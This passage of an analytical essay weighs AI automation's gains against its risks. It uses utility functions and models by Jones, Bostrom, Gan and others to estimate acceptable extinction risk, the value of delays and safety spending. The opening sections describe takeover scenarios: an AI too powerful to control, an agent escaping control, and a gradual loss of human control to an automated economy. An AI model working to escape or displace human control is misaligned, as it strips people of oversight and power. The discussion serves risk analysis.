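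In the "alien intelligence" case, the AI itself is the threat. Jones quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who asks how people could keep power forever over entities more powerful than they are. This risk does depend on how many kinds of tasks the AI can do, because a system that can write software but can't plan, persuade or manage money has fewer ways to escape control.

People could also lose control gradually, by handing over one decision after another. Aguirre expects competition to force this on companies, armies and political parties, even if none of them wants it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a scenario in which countries agree to limit automation but the agreements fail, because any country that cheats captures the others' markets. Most people in the scenario don't resist, because the automated economy at first makes their lives better.

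| Risk | Does it need near-total coverage? | Does it need generality? | Does it need long-horizon agency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of one strong ability | No | No | No, though it helps the attacker |
| Accident with one strong ability | No | No | Sometimes |
| Sudden loss of control to a broad agent | No, but coverage makes recovery harder | Yes | Yes |
| Gradual loss of control to an automated economy | Yes, or close to it | No, many specialised systems could be enough | Partly |

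Gradual loss of control is the only risk that rises closely with the share of tasks automated, so it best fits the claim that the largest gains and the gravest dangers come together. The dangers from a broadly capable agent could arise years before robots are good enough to finish automating physical work. Misuse and accidents in a single field can come even earlier.

Aguirre's account is therefore least convincing about systems without the full combination. He says Tool AI carries risks that people can govern, "like those of other powerful technologies". That may be true of most tools, but a narrow system that made engineered viruses easy to design could be catastrophic without autonomy. He also writes that AI is already causing many of the harms he fears, so those harms can't require the full combination.

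### How long the gap could last

Jones thinks AI either already matches the best software engineers at everything they do on a computer or will within five years. In his simulation based on past patterns, growth becomes noticeably faster in about 75 years, while Bayesian Investor forecasts explosive growth in about 14 years.

Suppose misuse has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, which is also an invented number. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 13% over 14 years and 53% over 75 years. If better defences halve the yearly risk every decade, those chances fall to 9% and 14%. A long wait for the gains is therefore much less dangerous if people use it to improve their defences.

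The gap is also smaller for gains that fall short of an explosion. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, for example, the burst begins before 2030. His remark in June that "the good takes a long time to arrive" applies more to explosive growth than to a burst.

### Leaving some tasks to people

Stopping at, say, 80% of tasks would not avoid every danger, though people who connect the danger with full automation may assume it would. If a country reserved nursing, teaching, construction and court judgments for people, they would keep some influence over the economy, which might prevent a gradual loss of control. But this would not protect the country's banks from AI that is good at hacking, because that ability is among the 80%. Reducing that risk would take better defences and limits on who can use the AI for hacking, even if it performed only 5% of the country's tasks.

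## Value what is lost by stopping at partial automation

Leaving tasks to people also keeps output below what full automation would allow. At σ = 0.3, automating all cognitive work raises output by 19% if nobody changes jobs and by 78% if workers move freely, while full automation could raise it without limit. Whether the extra output is worth a risk of catastrophe depends on how much it would improve the lives of people who would already be richer than they are today.

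### From output to welfare

Economists usually describe how well off a person is with a utility function. The standard one is

$$u(c) = \bar{u} + \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

where c is what the person consumes in a year and ū is a constant that makes being alive better than being dead. The curvature γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to a half if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2 and an eighth if γ is 3. At γ = 1, the formula becomes ū + log c.

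If γ is above 1, utility can never exceed ū, however much a person consumes. We can therefore work out what share of the greatest possible gain a given rise in consumption captures. If consumption multiplies by G, the share is

$$1 - G^{1-\gamma}$$

which is 1 − 1/G when γ is 2. The table applies this to results from the section on automating only some tasks, all with σ at 0.3. With γ at 1, utility has no upper limit and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount, so that column counts doublings.

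| What AI takes over | G | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cognitive work, nobody changes jobs | 1.19 | 0.25 doublings | 8% | 16% | 29% |
| All cognitive work, workers move freely | 1.78 | 0.8 doublings | 25% | 44% | 68% |
| 95% of tasks, nobody changes jobs | 3.6 | 1.8 doublings | 47% | 72% | 92% |
| 95% of tasks, workers move freely | 72 | 6.2 doublings | 88% | 99% | Almost 100% |

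With γ at 2, an economy that stops at a 3.6-fold rise already has almost three quarters of everything that growth could ever add.

The table assumes that consumption rises as fast as output, which may overstate consumption growth during an investment boom in data centres and robots. If investment went from 20% to 40% of output, a 1.78-fold rise in output would raise consumption only 1.34-fold, and the share captured at γ = 2 would be 25% instead of 44%.

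The evidence on γ is weak. *Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies and, after correcting for publication bias, found a mean of 1 in economics and 2 to 7 in finance. A value of 1 makes the γ = 2 column harder to rely on, because at 1 the upper limit disappears. *The Elasticity of Marginal Utility of Income for Distributional Weighting* (Acland and Greenberg, 2023) also reports considerable uncertainty, and Hammitt (2026) argues that every way of measuring how the value of income changes needs strong assumptions. Nobody has observed a population whose consumption rose 72-fold within a lifetime, so using any of these estimates here is a long extrapolation.

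### The risk that faster growth is worth

In *The AI Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2024) uses this function to calculate how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. In his model, consumption grows by 2% a year without AI. With AI, it grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, but there is a one-time chance at the start that everybody dies. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year.

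| γ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth and longer lives | Singularity and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

If γ is 1, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that many economists use values above 1.

With γ at 2, a singularity justifies only slightly more risk than 10% growth does. Set today's consumption to 1, so that utility is ū − 1/c. If a year of life is worth six times today's annual consumption, ū is 7, and infinite consumption raises utility from 6 to 7. A one-in-seven chance of losing everything would cancel that gain. But consumption would also grow without AI, and with Jones's discounting, ordinary growth delivers half of the gain. The largest acceptable risk is therefore one in 14, or 7.1%.

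Jones doesn't take it this far, but the same arithmetic can be used to value going beyond partial automation. Suppose partial automation immediately multiplies consumption by G, and growth then returns to 2%. The remaining gain and the risk worth taking for it are both smaller by a factor of G. That risk falls from 7.1% to 6.0% if G is 1.19, 4.0% if G is 1.78, 2.0% if G is 3.6 and 0.1% if G is 72. Even if growth stopped completely after partial automation, these figures would only double.

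Jones also considers a risk that builds up for as long as people keep using the AI. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% chance of extinction each year, the best policy with γ at 1 is to use it for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold over that time, and the total risk of extinction reaches one in three. With γ at 2, people should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, they shouldn't use the AI at all under any of the three values of γ.

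### Longer lives

In the last two columns of Jones's table, AI also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The acceptable risk then exceeds 25% even if γ is 3. Unlike extra consumption, extra years of life don't lose their value as people get richer.

Almost all of that increase comes from medicine. With γ at 2, Jones's formula gives an acceptable risk of 26% if AI halves the death rate without speeding up growth, and 29% if growth also rises to 10%. If partial automation had already halved the death rate, full automation would add only growth, and the acceptable risk would be 4.3%. The loss from stopping at partial automation therefore depends much more on which medical advances people would give up than on how much output they would give up.

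### A delay instead of a permanent stop

If automation stops permanently, people lose the remaining gain from full automation in every future year, rather than only during a delay. Suppose partial automation has raised consumption 3.6-fold and γ is 2. Annual utility is then 7 − 1/3.6, or 6.72, and it can't exceed 7, so full automation could add at most 0.28 a year. Over a ten-year delay, people would lose at most 2.8, the same as if their lives were five months shorter.

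The delay may also make AI safer. Suppose AI would bring infinite consumption today with a 10% risk of extinction, and waiting would leave consumption growing at 2%. Under Jones's assumptions with γ at 2, a ten-year wait is worthwhile if it brings the risk below 9.3%. If AI would also halve the death rate, the risk has to fall below 4.5%. Houlden's essay (2024), also called *'The AI Dilemma'*, adds pauses to Jones's model. After correcting a programming error in August 2025, Houlden reported that pausing was best in some cases.

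Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, estimates how much value an AI company's customers would lose from a shorter delay. The company first puts all its computing into safety research, then follows its original development schedule up to a year late while still using all spare computing for safety. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services, including everything they would have received in the first two. If safety research is more productive, seven and a half months of it are enough, and the loss is 4.1%. These figures only illustrate the trade-off, because the 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

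### Bostrom's case against long delays

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates a much larger loss from waiting. He counts only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. Bostrom compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

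Bostrom's 97% limit depends mostly on how many years of life superintelligence would add and how heavily he discounts future years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. The 97% limit also gives a year of life in the distant future the same weight as next year. With a 3% discount rate, which Bostrom also considers, his simplest model gives a limit of about 44%.

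In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom concludes that delaying launch is sometimes best. If the risk starts at 20% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, the best delay is eight months, or 2.6 years with 3% discounting. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years, or 11.3 with discounting. He expects safety research to be most productive once researchers can study the actual system, so he often favours developing it quickly and then pausing briefly before widespread use.

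About 170,000 people die every day, or 620 million over ten years. That is roughly the most lives that could be lost by delaying superintelligence ten years, because it assumes superintelligence would prevent every death from the first day. Bostrom's model exaggerates the loss by turning 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. Among eight billion people, that would mean 200 million deaths a year, compared with about 62 million in reality. At the model's death rate, a ten-year delay would be a mistake even if it eliminated a 20% risk of extinction. At the real rate, the delay would be worthwhile if it brought that risk below about 14%, which safety research could achieve by cutting the risk by 3.5% a year.

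In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out consent, future generations and most of what living people want. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit similarly argued that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that years of healthy life don't measure either. Another commenter pointed out that AI could lead to something worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls it.

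Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse this way of judging outcomes as the whole truth, and that it helps to analyse one part of a complicated question at a time. That is a reasonable defence of the paper as philosophy, but it also means that nobody should use the 97% to guide policy.

His list of ways a pause could go wrong is more useful for policy. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects, and a brief pause might become a permanent ban. If people discount the future at 2% a year, a one-in-ten chance that a ten-year pause becomes permanent raises the expected loss of consumption benefits by almost half.

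### Which gains need full automation

AI may be able to lengthen lives without automating every task. Automated research could find new treatments while people still build houses, teach children and run hospitals. But Bostrom doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would quickly reduce death rates, because new medicines have to pass long clinical trials and then reach billions of people.

Clinical trials would slow medical progress even after full automation, because machines can't shorten the wait for results. The more this wait limits progress, the less is lost by stopping at partial automation.

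Bostrom accepts that medical progress without superintelligence would change his answer. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch superintelligence, because most people alive today would live to see it. A commenter complained that he treats this only as a variation, although it is the most obvious alternative to building superintelligence soon. The complaint is fair, because the case for hurrying depends on having no other way to save the same lives.

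Free time is a clearer case. Partial automation can shorten the working week, but only full automation could make all work optional, because somebody would otherwise still have to do whatever machines can't, including night shifts and dangerous repairs.

### Spending on safety instead of stopping

A country could also keep automating and pay to make AI safer. American agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts with a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade. He assumes that money can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers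 the risk to 0.67%.

Jones repeated the calculation with 10 million combinations of assumptions. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of cases, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. The result therefore depends on a guess about how much spending reduces the risk. In February 2026, Jones suggested that a far smaller amount would be easy to justify: a third of 1% of American GDP, or about $100 billion.

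A delay can be just as expensive. If AI would raise growth from 2% to 10%, starting two years late leaves output 14% lower in every later year than it would otherwise have been. The choice between spending and delay therefore depends on how much risk each removes, and safety research may need both money and time.

### What the sums leave out

The value of growth depends on who receives the income. Suppose ten people each consume 1 unit, and total consumption then rises 3.6-fold. With γ at 2, they capture 72% of the possible gain if they share the increase equally. If one person gets the whole increase, the average is only 10%, which is less than the 16% they would capture by equally sharing a 19% rise. Full automation makes such concentration more likely, because labour's share of income falls towards zero in Restrepo's model. Jones points out that there would be an enormous amount to redistribute,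 but governments would have to do it.

**The value of work.** Jones thinks it is good that people work less as they get richer, but he also thinks some work is meaningful. The utility function includes only consumption, so it leaves out the relief of leaving a bad job and the loss of a good one. Jones suggests that people may choose to keep human work in music, art and sport even if machines could do it.

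**New goods.** In 1900, nobody could buy antibiotics, whatever their income. A fixed upper limit on utility may undervalue inventions that offer something new rather than more of existing goods. In the earlier example of an automated economy that invents a second good, each extra unit of that good adds the same satisfaction, so utility has no upper limit. If AI research produced many goods like that, the γ = 2 column would understate the loss from stopping at partial automation.

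When Jones gives future people almost as much weight as present ones, the acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI only raises consumption. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, even with γ at 3. The 91% figure assumes that medicine would never improve without AI. If the same medical improvements would arrive safely 50 years later without it, the acceptable risk falls to about 22%.

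The case for caution holds even if we count only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. Jones's figure of 15.8% of GDP also leaves out future generations, and it rises to 29.5% if he counts as many future people as there are people today.

### The usual mistake

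Stopping at partial automation can reduce utility by a much smaller percentage than it reduces GDP, which is how people often measure the loss. An economy that stops at 3.6 times today's output when it could have reached 72 times gives up 95% of its potential output. With equal sharing and γ at 2, utility is 6.72 instead of 6.99, a loss of about 4%. With γ at 1, the loss is 29%, which is still serious.

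GDP can also make the loss look too small. If stopping early delayed a treatment that would have halved the death rate, output might hardly change during the delay, even though the treatment could have saved millions of lives.
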